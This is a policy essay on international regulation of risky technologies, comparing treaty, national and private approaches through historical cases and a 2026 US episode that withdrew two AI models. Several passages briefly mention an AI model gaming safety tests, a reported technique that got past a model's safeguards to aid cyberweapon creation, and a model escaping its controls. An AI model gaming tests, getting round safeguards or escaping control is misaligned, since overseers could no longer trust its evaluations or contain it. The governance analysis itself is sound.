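The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that markets cannot survive without public protection. In nineteenth-century Britain, politicians deliberately created a free market in labour, for example by cutting back poor relief in 1834. Workers and reformers then pressed for limits, and Parliament passed laws on factory hours and public health. In what Polanyi called the "double movement", markets expand and society moves to protect itself from the results. The conflict is sharpest over labour, land and money because, unlike bread, they are not produced for sale. Businesses also wanted protection, and relied on central banks to shield them from sudden shortages of money.

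Polanyi feared that protection would arrive late and in a destructive form. In the 1930s governments raised tariffs and abandoned the gold standard, which had tied their currencies together, and in several countries fascists took power. By the same reasoning, people who lose their livelihoods or safety to a new technology may support a crude ban if nobody offers them anything better. However, Polanyi was describing people who organised against harm in their own country, so his account gives much less reason to expect a protective movement when the victims live abroad.

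In a 1982 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist John Ruggie used Polanyi's ideas to explain the period after 1945. Western governments reopened their markets to one another but kept the means to protect their own people from the resulting shocks. Ruggie called this compromise "embedded liberalism". The rules of the International Monetary Fund allowed members to control movements of capital. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 let a country temporarily restrict imports if a sudden surge seriously injured its producers. Governments accepted international rules partly because those rules left room for full employment policies and social insurance at home.

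A technology treaty on this model would set common limits and leave each state free to decide how to support the workers, firms or regions that those limits hurt. Ruggie thought the post-war order depended on both American power and a purpose that Western governments shared. Today's leading AI powers have much less purpose in common.

Compensation has to be selective, or it becomes a way to stop all change. Pigou believed that mothers' factory work shortly before and after childbirth harmed children, but that any ban should come with relief for the families it made poor. But he rejected the argument that towns should delay electric lighting to protect their investment in gas. The gas works' losses from lower prices were gains for its customers. By this reasoning, a government may owe help to people a safety rule makes poor, but it does not owe established firms protection from better products.

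### Answering to the people at risk

A government, at least in a democracy, answers to everyone on its territory, including people who never bought the product, while a private safety body answers to its members or customers. In a 1907 case, the state of Georgia asked the US Supreme Court to stop copper smelters in neighbouring Tennessee from destroying its forests. The court held that the state had "the last word" on whether its people should breathe pure air. Georgia could therefore insist that the damage stop, where a private landowner might have had to accept money for it.

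The argument is weaker for governments that do not face free elections. It is weaker still across borders, because foreign victims have no vote in the country that creates the risk. Their own government has to speak for them, and it needs a rule it can appeal to.

### The smelter at Trail

The best-known statement of that rule comes from a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the United States border. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) records that the smelting company built two 409-foot chimneys in 1925 and 1927 and greatly increased production. Sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State.

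At first the parties did roughly what Coase would later recommend. A farmer named J. H. Stroh complained in 1926, and the Canadian company investigated and paid a number of farmers for their losses. An earlier smelter on the American side had gone further and paid dozens of landowners for "smoke easements", the right to send smoke over their land. The Canadian company may not have had that option, since some argued that Washington state law barred it from acquiring such rights. In 1928 local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the individual settlements stopped.

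The two governments then took over, and a joint commission valued the damage done before 1932 at $350,000. Canada agreed to pay this sum in a 1935 convention, which also set up a tribunal of three arbitrators. In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage to land and timber between 1932 and October 1937. It refused claims for livestock and town property because the United States had not proved them. It also refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because that loss was too indirect.

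The case is famous for the principle in its final ruling of 1941: no state may use its territory, or allow others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". The tribunal held Canada responsible for the conduct of a private company. It found no international precedent on air pollution and relied on US Supreme Court cases, including Georgia's.

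The tribunal's rules for the smelter did more than the money to solve the problem. Scientists studied the valley for three years with balloons, aircraft and automatic gas recorders, and found that sulphur built up overhead on still nights and sank to the ground soon after sunrise. The tribunal therefore required the smelter to adjust its emissions to the wind and the season, and allowed the rules to change as methods improved. It found no damage after October 1937, by which time the smelter had installed equipment to capture sulphur.

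The case is an encouraging precedent, but an easy one. It involved one smelter, a known gas and two friendly governments, and still took 15 years from the first formal complaint to the final ruling. The arbitration also required Canada's consent.

### Due diligence

Later lawyers extended the principle from fumes to other dangers. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), written by a United Nations body of legal experts, require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad or at least minimise the risk. They cover activities likely to cause significant harm and those with a small chance of causing disaster. States that might be harmed can demand consultation but cannot veto the project.

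The standard is due diligence, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts but not to guarantee success. It has to find out which activities on its territory are dangerous, pass suitable laws and enforce them. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse in 1986 poisoned the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry diligently enough. A government cannot excuse itself by saying that its laws gave it no power to act. Britain made a similar argument after the American Civil War, when the United States sought damages for the *Alabama*, a warship that a British yard had built for the Confederacy. The arbitrators answered that a state must amend its laws if they are insufficient.

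The Commission limited the articles to harm through "physical consequences" to keep out disputes over monetary and social policy. They would probably cover a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory. They fit AI less well, since fraud or disinformation lacks the physical link the Commission described, and a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital is a borderline case. The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the later part of the Commission's work, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them. According to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, no UN treaty had resulted from them by July 2015.

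In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied the duty to climate change. It held that the duty protects the climate even though the harm comes from the combined emissions of all states, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another. The required diligence rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm and with a state's capabilities, and for the climate it is "stringent". A state must regulate private companies, and failing to do so is the state's own wrongful act even though it did not burn the fuel.

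The judges also found that states have a duty to cooperate in protecting the environment, because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. This is close to the third premise of the case for joint rules, but it doesn't specify what governments should agree on. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, the opinion is not legally binding, though all 15 judges supported it and it carries considerable weight. Because the opinion concerns the environment, a lawyer would have to argue by analogy to apply it to AI. The court's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case might help, because it held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states, and did not limit this duty to pollution.

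### Why liability is not enough

If courts could always find the cause of harm and make the company responsible pay in full, companies would have good reason to take precautions without a regulator telling them to. This system is attractive in many cases because companies often know their technology better than the regulator does. It fails when the harm costs more than the company can pay.

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $1,000 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It is well worth the money, because it prevents $1 billion of expected harm. But a company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that in court, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $10 million. If victims could trace the disaster to the company only half the time, the reduction would be $5 million. The company would do better financially to skip the precaution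 unless a rule required it beforehand. To write such a rule, however, the regulator has to know which precautions work.

Harm is hard to trace even when the suspected cause is a single smelter. In the Trail Smelter case, the arbitrators thought fumes had contributed to a shortage of young trees, but they could not separate that effect from those of fire and logging. With AI, more parties could be responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient may be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but the EU never adopted it.

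Insurance helps with part of the problem. American firms were reluctant to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s because one accident could ruin them and insurers would not cover the whole loss. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Tran recounts, operators bought private insurance up to a limit of $50–65 million and the federal government agreed to cover claims above it. Tran warns that copying this for AI would leave the public with the large losses while companies kept the profits. Such a guarantee also gives companies even less reason to be careful, so a government that offers one needs safety rules as well.

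Even good rules will not prevent every accident. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* deal with harm that occurs even though the state has met all its duties to prevent it. Compensation still matters in those cases, but, as the Commission observed in 2001, it often cannot restore what people had before.

### The Basel Accord

Banking regulators tried to secure both stability and fair competition with a single rule on capital, which is roughly the money a bank's owners have at stake. Capital absorbs losses before depositors suffer, so banks with more of it are safer. But bankers dislike high requirements because they limit how much a bank can lend for each dollar its owners put in. A country that demanded more capital than its neighbours could therefore lose business to them.

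In June 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt, a bank that had already received German marks from its trading partners but had not yet paid them the dollars it owed. The central banks of the leading industrial countries responded by creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, and several large American banks had lent more to Latin America than their entire capital. Congress wanted stricter capital requirements, but American banks objected that Japanese rivals with less capital would take their customers. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard. Banks from other countries might then have had to meet it in New York and London, and the Committee reached a wider agreement in July 1988.

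The accord required internationally active banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets by the end of 1992, with each asset weighted by its supposed risk. At least half had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' equity and published reserves. The main weights for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and for private borrowers were these:

| Borrower | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million loan |
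|---|---|---|
| Government of an OECD country | 0% | $0 |
| Bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Household with a mortgage | 50% | $4 million |
| Private company | 100% | $8 million |

The agreement was soft law, which the Committee had no legal power to impose. Its members wrote the standard into their own regulations, and the European Community put it into directives that bound its member states. More than 100 countries eventually wrote some version into law, including many with no seat on the Committee. Banks in those countries wanted to borrow and open branches abroad, and a bank below 8% looked weak to foreign regulators and lenders.

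In a 1999 review for the Committee, Patricia Jackson and colleagues reported that the average capital ratio of large banks in the leading industrial countries had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They could not be sure how much of the rise was due to the accord. The evidence on fair competition is less favourable. Regulators could let banks count up to 45% of unrealised gains on shares as capital, which suited Japanese banks with large shareholdings. The economist John Wagster found in 1996 that the accord had not removed Japanese banks' advantage in funding costs.

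The financial crisis of 2008 exposed larger faults. The accord required the same capital for loans to the safest and the shakiest companies, so a bank could earn more on risky loans without holding more capital. Banks also moved loans into separate companies and promised to lend to those companies if investors withdrew. The accord required no capital for such promises if they lasted a year or less. When investors withdrew in 2007, much of the risk returned to the banks. A revised accord of 2004, which many European banks were just adopting, let large banks use their own models to estimate risk.

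The British lender Northern Rock met its capital requirement in the summer of 2007 and planned to raise its dividend. In September, its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The bank relied on short-term borrowing from other financial firms, and the Basel accord had no rule on such borrowing. After the crisis, the Basel Committee added requirements for ready cash and a limit on total borrowing.

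The banking example shows that regulators can give competitors nearly equal conditions and still measure the wrong thing, which gives firms everywhere a reason to make the same mistake. A common AI standard based on a few tests could fail in a similar way if developers learned to pass the tests without making their systems safer. Still, the example does not prove that banks would have been safer without a common minimum.

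### When governments cause the danger

Governments have created many of the worst technology risks themselves. The Soviet state built and ran the reactor at Chernobyl. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Tran expects AI policy to follow the logic of an arms race more than cooperation. A government that subsidises its developers to beat a rival is a poor judge of how careful those developers should be, even before the industry starts to influence its regulators.

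Defenders of public authority reply that this is a reason to bind governments, and that only other governments can do so. A standards body can withdraw a company's certificate, but it can't stop a weapons programme. International law already treats some state support for harmful activities as potentially wrongful. The International Court of Justice held that a state may breach its duties by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. The International Law Commission was more cautious about weapons. Under its articles, a stockpile can count as a hazardous activity because it might explode by accident, but the articles don't cover the use of those weapons in war.

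The reply shows that governments have to be part of any solution. It gives less reason to think that they will restrain themselves, particularly as both the Council of Europe's AI convention and the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues leave out military systems. The record on nuclear testing is mixed. After years of public alarm about fallout, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. But the three governments moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons, and France and China did not join the agreement and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

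## The case for national rules and the pull of large markets

Governments can each regulate a dangerous technology without agreeing on a common rule. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a month before the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature. Advocates of national rules expect most of the protection to come from laws like the AI Act, partly because foreign firms will comply to keep their customers in large markets. They also argue that many risks mostly harm the country that tolerates them, which gives that country enough reason to act.

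### When a spillover needs an international rule

In *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik (2020) argues that an effect on other countries is not enough to justify an international rule. He uses examples like speed limits and schools. A country's speed limit affects how much petrol its drivers burn, and so the world price of oil, and its schools affect which goods it can export cheaply, but hardly anyone wants a treaty on either.

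Rodrik accepts two grounds for global rules. The first is a global public good. In his model, each country's welfare depends on its own policy, *a*, and on a worldwide result, *G*, which is the sum of every country's policy weighted by the country's size. A small country has a weight close to zero, so it sets *a* as if it had no effect on *G*. If the policy is costly at home, as limits on greenhouse gases are, the country does as little as it can.

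The other ground is a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, which benefits the home country only by harming others and leaves the world as a whole poorer. For example, a country that dominates the supply of a rare metal can restrict exports to push up the price. Rodrik finds very few economic policies of this kind: tariffs that exploit a large country's power over prices, international cartels, policies that pursue a trade surplus at other countries' expense, and pure tax havens.

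Most policies that governments argue about fit neither description. Some are "beggar-thyself" policies, whose costs fall mainly on the country that adopts them, such as President Trump's first-term steel tariffs. Rodrik even attributes the 2008 financial crisis to a failure of national government. Lax American regulation hurt other countries, but it hurt the United States first, so American regulators "needed a better sense of the national interest" rather than more concern for foreigners.

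Defenders of international rules reply that a treaty can help a government refuse domestic lobbies, because a minister can say that the rules forbid a favour. Rodrik doubts that international officials can tell a foolish policy from one that suits local conditions, and thinks democracies are entitled to make their own mistakes in any case. Lobbies also influence international negotiations, and American banks had so much influence on the Basel capital rules that closer coordination before 2008 could easily have made regulation worse.

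This argument is less convincing when the country that takes a risk also collects the profits. Suppose a country gains $10 billion from lax rules and expects to lose $8 billion from accidents, while its neighbours expect to lose $20 billion. Lax rules serve its national interest, so a better debate at home would not change its decision. Rodrik accepts that countries can sometimes bargain in such cases. Here the neighbours could pay the country more than $2 billion to tighten its rules, if they could agree on how to share the cost.

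Rodrik's alternative is "democracy-enhancing global governance", in which international rules would leave most decisions to each country but set standards for how it makes them. A government might have to publish its reasons, hear from the people affected and use scientific evidence. World Trade Organization rules already require scientific evidence for some health restrictions on imports. A government could remain free to allow an AI model but have to publish the test results behind its decision. Rodrik claims only that such rules might help somewhat, and he doubts they would have stopped Trump's tariffs. The rules would probably do even less in a country without free elections or an independent press.

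### Four technology risks under the test

Rodrik wrote about trade and finance, where the usual danger is bad economic policy rather than disaster. Still, the test separates some technology risks from others quite well.

An ozone-depleting chemical is a clear case for international rules. Suppose a country has 1% of the world's people and uses 1% of the chemical. A ban would cost it $100 million and prevent $1 billion of harm worldwide, but only $10 million of that harm would be at home, so the country does not impose one. A country with 25% of the people and 25% of the use would pay $2.5 billion and prevent $6.25 billion of harm at home, so it would gain from a ban even if no other country acted. But the other 75% of emissions would continue, and it could not stop them with its own laws.

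An unsafe consumer chatbot does not by itself justify a common international rule. If it gives dangerous medical advice, most of the victims are its users, and their own government can fine the seller or block the service. A government that does neither is mainly failing its own people. Some countries lack the staff to test chatbots, but other governments can share their test results without imposing a common rule. A common rule is justified if the same model can help someone in one country attack a hospital's computers in another.

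An engineered pathogen is a less straightforward case, because an outbreak would probably hit its country of origin early. That gives the government some reason to make laboratories safe. But suppose stricter precautions cost $50 million a year and prevent an expected $1 billion of harm worldwide, 4% of it at home. The benefit to the country's own people would be $40 million, less than the cost, so the government would not adopt the precautions. Laboratory safety also does not add up across countries as Rodrik's formula assumes, since one careless laboratory can cause an outbreak however careful the others are. The pathogen passes the test, and an agreement would need to include the countries with the weakest laboratories.

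Subsidies for a race in frontier AI are the hardest case. Rodrik uses research subsidies as an example of a policy that countries should be free to choose, even though it can hurt foreign competitors. Domestic taxpayers pay for the subsidies, and foreign buyers may get better or cheaper products. On this view, AI subsidies don't need a treaty any more than university subsidies do.

The result is different if governments are paying for a lead over each other. Rodrik writes a country's welfare in such a contest as w(a) + T(a − b), where a is its own policy and b is its rival's. Here w is the effect at home, and T is a pure transfer from the country that does less to the country that does more. Suppose a subsidy of $a billion is worth $(a − a²/20) billion at home, and each extra billion also takes half a billion from the rival. Without the transfer, each country would spend $10 billion and gain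 $5 billion. With it, each does best by spending $15 billion, whatever the other does. The transfers then cancel out, and each country gains only $3.75 billion.

Rodrik suggests that competition between the United States and China in digital technology may open new areas of beggar-thy-neighbour policy. Military advantage is a plausible example, because one side's gain weakens the other. AI subsidies could also pass the test by contributing to a global public bad, if a faster race makes a worldwide disaster more likely. But a treaty that would help the world might not help every party to it. Rodrik points out that tax havens and cartel members would lose from rules against them, and so have no reason to sign. A country that expects to win the AI race is in a similar position.

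### How California cleaned up cars elsewhere

Even where a risk crosses borders, a treaty may be unnecessary if one country's rules spread to the others. The standard example is car exhaust. In 1967 Congress allowed California, which had severe smog, to set stricter limits than the federal government, and in 1977 it let other states copy them. Carmakers did not want to lose so many buyers, so they built cars that met the limits.

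The political scientist David Vogel called this upward pull the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). A large market with strict rules changes what exporters make. Once carmakers have paid to make cleaner cars for that market, they have less reason to oppose strict rules at home. They may even want them, because rivals that sell only at home would then have to pay too. In the 1980s, German carmakers, which already fitted catalytic converters for American buyers, were more willing than French and Italian ones to accept strict European emissions limits.

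As many as 67 countries, 36 of them developing countries, have adopted car-emission standards from developed countries, although no international agreement required it. Perkins and Neumayer, in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found that developing countries tend to have stricter standards if they export cars and parts to countries with strict standards. This correlation does not prove that exports were the cause, but it is what Vogel's theory predicts.

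The effect is much weaker for pollution from factories. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied overall spending on pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. This makes sense because a buyer in Los Angeles can insist on a clean car, but the car is the same whether a clean or a dirty factory made it.

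California's influence also depends on federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions that cancelled this permission for several of the state's newer vehicle rules. A national government is in a stronger position because no higher government can cancel its laws.

### The Brussels effect and AI models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. Firms that want European customers must follow European rules, and often find it cheaper to make one version of a product for the whole world. After the EU required a common charging socket for phones, Apple changed the iPhone's socket everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rule, partly because their own exporters already follow it.

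Bradford names five conditions for this to happen. They hold only partly for AI models:

| Condition | AI models |
|---|---|
| The market is too large to abandon | Mostly holds. The EU has about 450 million people, but a developer that gives its model away has few sales there to lose. |
| Regulators have the capacity to enforce the rules | Partly holds. The European Commission has a specialised AI Office and can impose large fines, but developers know far more about their models than it does. |
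| The rules are stricter than those elsewhere | Holds for many rules on the most capable models, although the EU has delayed parts of the AI Act under competitive pressure. |
| The target of the rules cannot easily move | Holds for rules tied to users in Europe, but not for rules tied to the place of training. |
| Firms cannot split production between markets | Mostly holds for training, but much less for features, filters and access. |

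The last condition matters most for safety. A frontier model costs so much to train that few developers would want to build a second one just for Europe. If European rules lead a developer to find and fix a dangerous ability before release, users in Brazil benefit too. But a developer can easily switch off a feature in one region or not release the model there. Meta's 2024 licenses for Llama models that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Apple released its AI features in the United States several months before it brought them to European iPhones.

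The AI Act covers foreign companies that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also covers some systems that operate entirely abroad, if people use their output in the EU. A firm in India that uses AI to rank job applicants for a Dutch employer could fall under the Act.

Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign developer of a general-purpose model must usually appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its technical documents and deals with the authorities. The developer must also publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. From August 2026 the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide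 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but users elsewhere would still have the same model.

### How Washington withdrew two models worldwide

The United States has a different kind of power because many of the leading developers are American companies. In June 2026 it used this power to make two AI models unavailable worldwide.

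On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructed officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order's section on the framework did not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

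A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

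Bradford's last condition applied here. Developers can separate users by location, as Meta and Apple did, but Anthropic could not separate them by citizenship, so Americans also lost access to the models under an order about foreigners.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the same technique as a narrow one that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws.

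The legal basis was also in doubt. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence to export something and takes effect without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. Export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Commerce could still argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on huge numbers of its answers.

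The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Both models returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government expanded early access to future models. The filter applied to Fable's users worldwide, so American pressure changed the model's safeguards in other countries too.

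Other developers took notice. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every developer, which made the scheme voluntary in name only. But a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

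Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by October. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Without the text, outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, reports that the review does not apply to open-weight models.

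On speed and reach, the episode supports the advocates of national rules. One government acted three days after a product's launch, and its decision took effect around the world within hours. No treaty body is likely to match that. But the decision fell far short of the procedural standards that Rodrik recommends. The government gave the company no detailed reasons in its letter, and foreign users lost the models without their own governments having any say. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set in law, transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

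### What a large market cannot reach

A government can control what firms sell in its market more easily than what people build and use elsewhere. The order took Fable 5 offline worldwide, but anyone who wanted to find the same software flaws could have used another model. Anthropic's tests showed that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find them too, so the ability that had worried officials was still available.

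Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can recall them once they are released. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that officials can track by serial number. Strict controls may also send foreign customers to less regulated suppliers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

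The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems and mostly exempts research on models before they reach the market. A developer in California or Shenzhen could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months without breaking European rules. If that model escaped its controls or helped an employee make a weapon, Europeans might be harmed even though the model was never sold in Europe.

Advocates of national rules can answer that people build frontier AI in only a few places. Training takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find and control than software. Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The United States and China could also regulate most frontier development through their own laws, without an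 international agreement.

A jurisdiction with a large market can also set conditions on how products are made. Rodrik defends a country's freedom to ban imports made with slave labour, even though the labour takes place abroad. Similarly, the EU could refuse a company's models unless it followed certain safety rules in all its laboratories, including for models it never released. This would close part of the gap for companies that want European customers. It would not affect foreign military programmes or developers that had already decided to do without Europe.

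In those cases, other countries would have to rely on the government of the country where the technology is developed. The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, each worry that strict rules at home would let the other get ahead.

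## The case for private standards and overlapping institutions

Even when governments hold back for fear of a rival, other bodies can make rules. Engineers' associations, scientific societies, industry groups and companies already write many of the rules that factories and laboratories follow, sometimes in countries whose governments agree on little. Advocates of private rules think most of the people who understand a technology and can respond quickly when it changes work outside government. Many also think a patchwork of partial arrangements works better than one central body. Someone can hold one of these views without the other, for example by wanting several small treaties but distrusting rules that an industry writes for itself.

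### How communities share a resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, spent decades studying how people manage shared resources. In Nepal, Ostrom and colleagues compared irrigation systems run by farmers with systems run by the government. The farmers' systems were usually in better repair, delivered more water to the fields at the far end and produced more rice. The standard theory of collective action, by contrast, predicts that people who share a fishery or a water supply will ruin it unless an outside authority stops them.

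Laboratory experiments gave similar results. Groups of eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as they put more into it. When they could not talk, they overused the resource even more than game theory predicted. Once they could talk, they agreed on limits and often kept them, although nobody could enforce them. Groups that chose to set up their own fines did best, earning about 90% of the highest possible return. In a version of the experiment with Colombian villagers, people took more from a forest under an official limit imposed from outside, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection, than when they discussed the problem among themselves.

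Ostrom looked for specific rules that worked everywhere and found none. But the systems that lasted had most of these features:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
- The monitors are users or answer to users.
- Penalties start low and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules.
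- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, organisations at several levels help to manage it.

The state has a role even in private governance. When seawater began to enter an overused groundwater basin on the California coast, the water companies and cities that pumped from it negotiated in a private association, but they also went to court and asked the legislature for a special district to replenish the water.

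Ostrom called a system polycentric if it has many formally independent centres of decision. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Ostrom (2009) accepted that no country could solve climate change alone, but argued against waiting for a global agreement that governments had failed to reach for decades. Households, cities and regions could start at once, and others could learn from their results. Ostrom cited an estimate that families could cut their emissions about 30% by insulating their homes and buying efficient cars.

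This argument suits climate change because any cut in emissions helps, even if only half the world's cities make one. With laboratories and AI developers, one careless actor can cause serious harm however careful the others are, for example by releasing a dangerous model that anyone can copy. Frontier AI also has only some of the features on Ostrom's list. The leading developers are few and know each other well, but most of the people they put at risk have no part in changing the rules.

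### Private bodies with global rules

Private standard-setting is already normal in much of the world economy. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, two political scientists, report in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that ISO and its sister body for electrical goods, the International Electrotechnical Commission, produce 85% of all international standards for manufactured products. A third private body, the International Accounting Standards Board, sets the rules for company accounts in more than 100 countries. Governments have handed over this work because common rules help trade and because their own officials often lack the expertise and staff. The World Trade Organization's treaty also directs governments to prefer international standards.

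Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and found that private standards bodies are highly political, even though participants argue in technical language. Those who hear about a proposed standard early and present a united position usually win. European firms tend to do this better for product standards, and American firms for financial standards.

The success of private technical standards does not show that private bodies could regulate dangerous technology equally well. Most technical standards solve a coordination problem. A manufacturer wants its plugs to fit other firms' sockets, so it gains by following the common standard and has little reason to cheat. A safety measure that costs money and mainly protects strangers creates a problem more like the prisoner's dilemma between countries A and B, where each does better by leaving the measure to the other. Abbott and Snidal (2010)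 make this distinction in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* and concentrate on the harder kind of problem, in labour conditions, human rights and the environment.

### The governance triangle

Abbott and Snidal place voluntary schemes for business on a triangle whose corners are states, firms and civil groups, such as charities and trade unions. A scheme's position depends on who runs it:

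| Who runs it | Example | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| States | Germany's Blue Angel environmental label (1978) | Limited knowledge of business and limited authority abroad |
| Firms | Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety code (1987) | Little independence |
| Civil groups | The Sullivan Principles (1977), for firms in apartheid South Africa | Little business expertise or money |
| States and firms | The Equator Principles on bank lending (2003) | Critics doubt their independence |
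| States and civil groups | Very few | Firms resist them |
| Firms and civil groups | The Forest Stewardship Council's timber label (1993) | No power to compel |
| All three | The Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds (2003) | Hard to negotiate |

Abbott and Snidal argue that good regulation needs expertise, independence, the ability to carry out the rules, and fair representation of the people concerned. They favour mixed schemes because no single group has all of these. They also see value in several schemes for one problem, because regulators can compare different methods and an industry would have to capture every scheme.

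A firm that can choose between private schemes can pick the most lenient, which gives the others a reason to relax their standards. Coverage is also uneven, because campaigners can embarrass a famous clothing brand more easily than a screw manufacturer that hardly anyone has heard of. Abbott and Snidal therefore want governments to "orchestrate" private schemes, for example by bringing the parties together, funding the better schemes and rewarding firms that join.

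Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, shows what can happen without enforcement. The industry created it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other American chemical firms and found no sign that members had reduced their pollution faster, and some evidence that they had reduced it more slowly. The code had no serious penalties at the time, so a polluting firm could join to help its reputation and change very little.

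### Many institutions or one

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, found one in climate policy, where United Nations talks ran alongside G20 agreements, World Bank funds, deals between pairs of countries and state laws such as California's. They thought this arose naturally because countries had different interests and started at different times. The overlap also had some unexpected benefits. According to some studies, for example, the Montreal Protocol on ozone had done more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time.

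Keohane and Victor had two practical complaints about relying on one central body. The first was that it was inflexible. Kazakhstan tried for more than ten years to join the countries with emissions limits under Kyoto so that it could take part in carbon trading, but the procedures kept it out. The second was that its mistakes were hard to correct. Studies suggested that two-thirds or more of the credits from Kyoto's scheme for clean investment in poorer countries did not represent real emissions cuts, yet many governments pressed for more credits instead of better ones.

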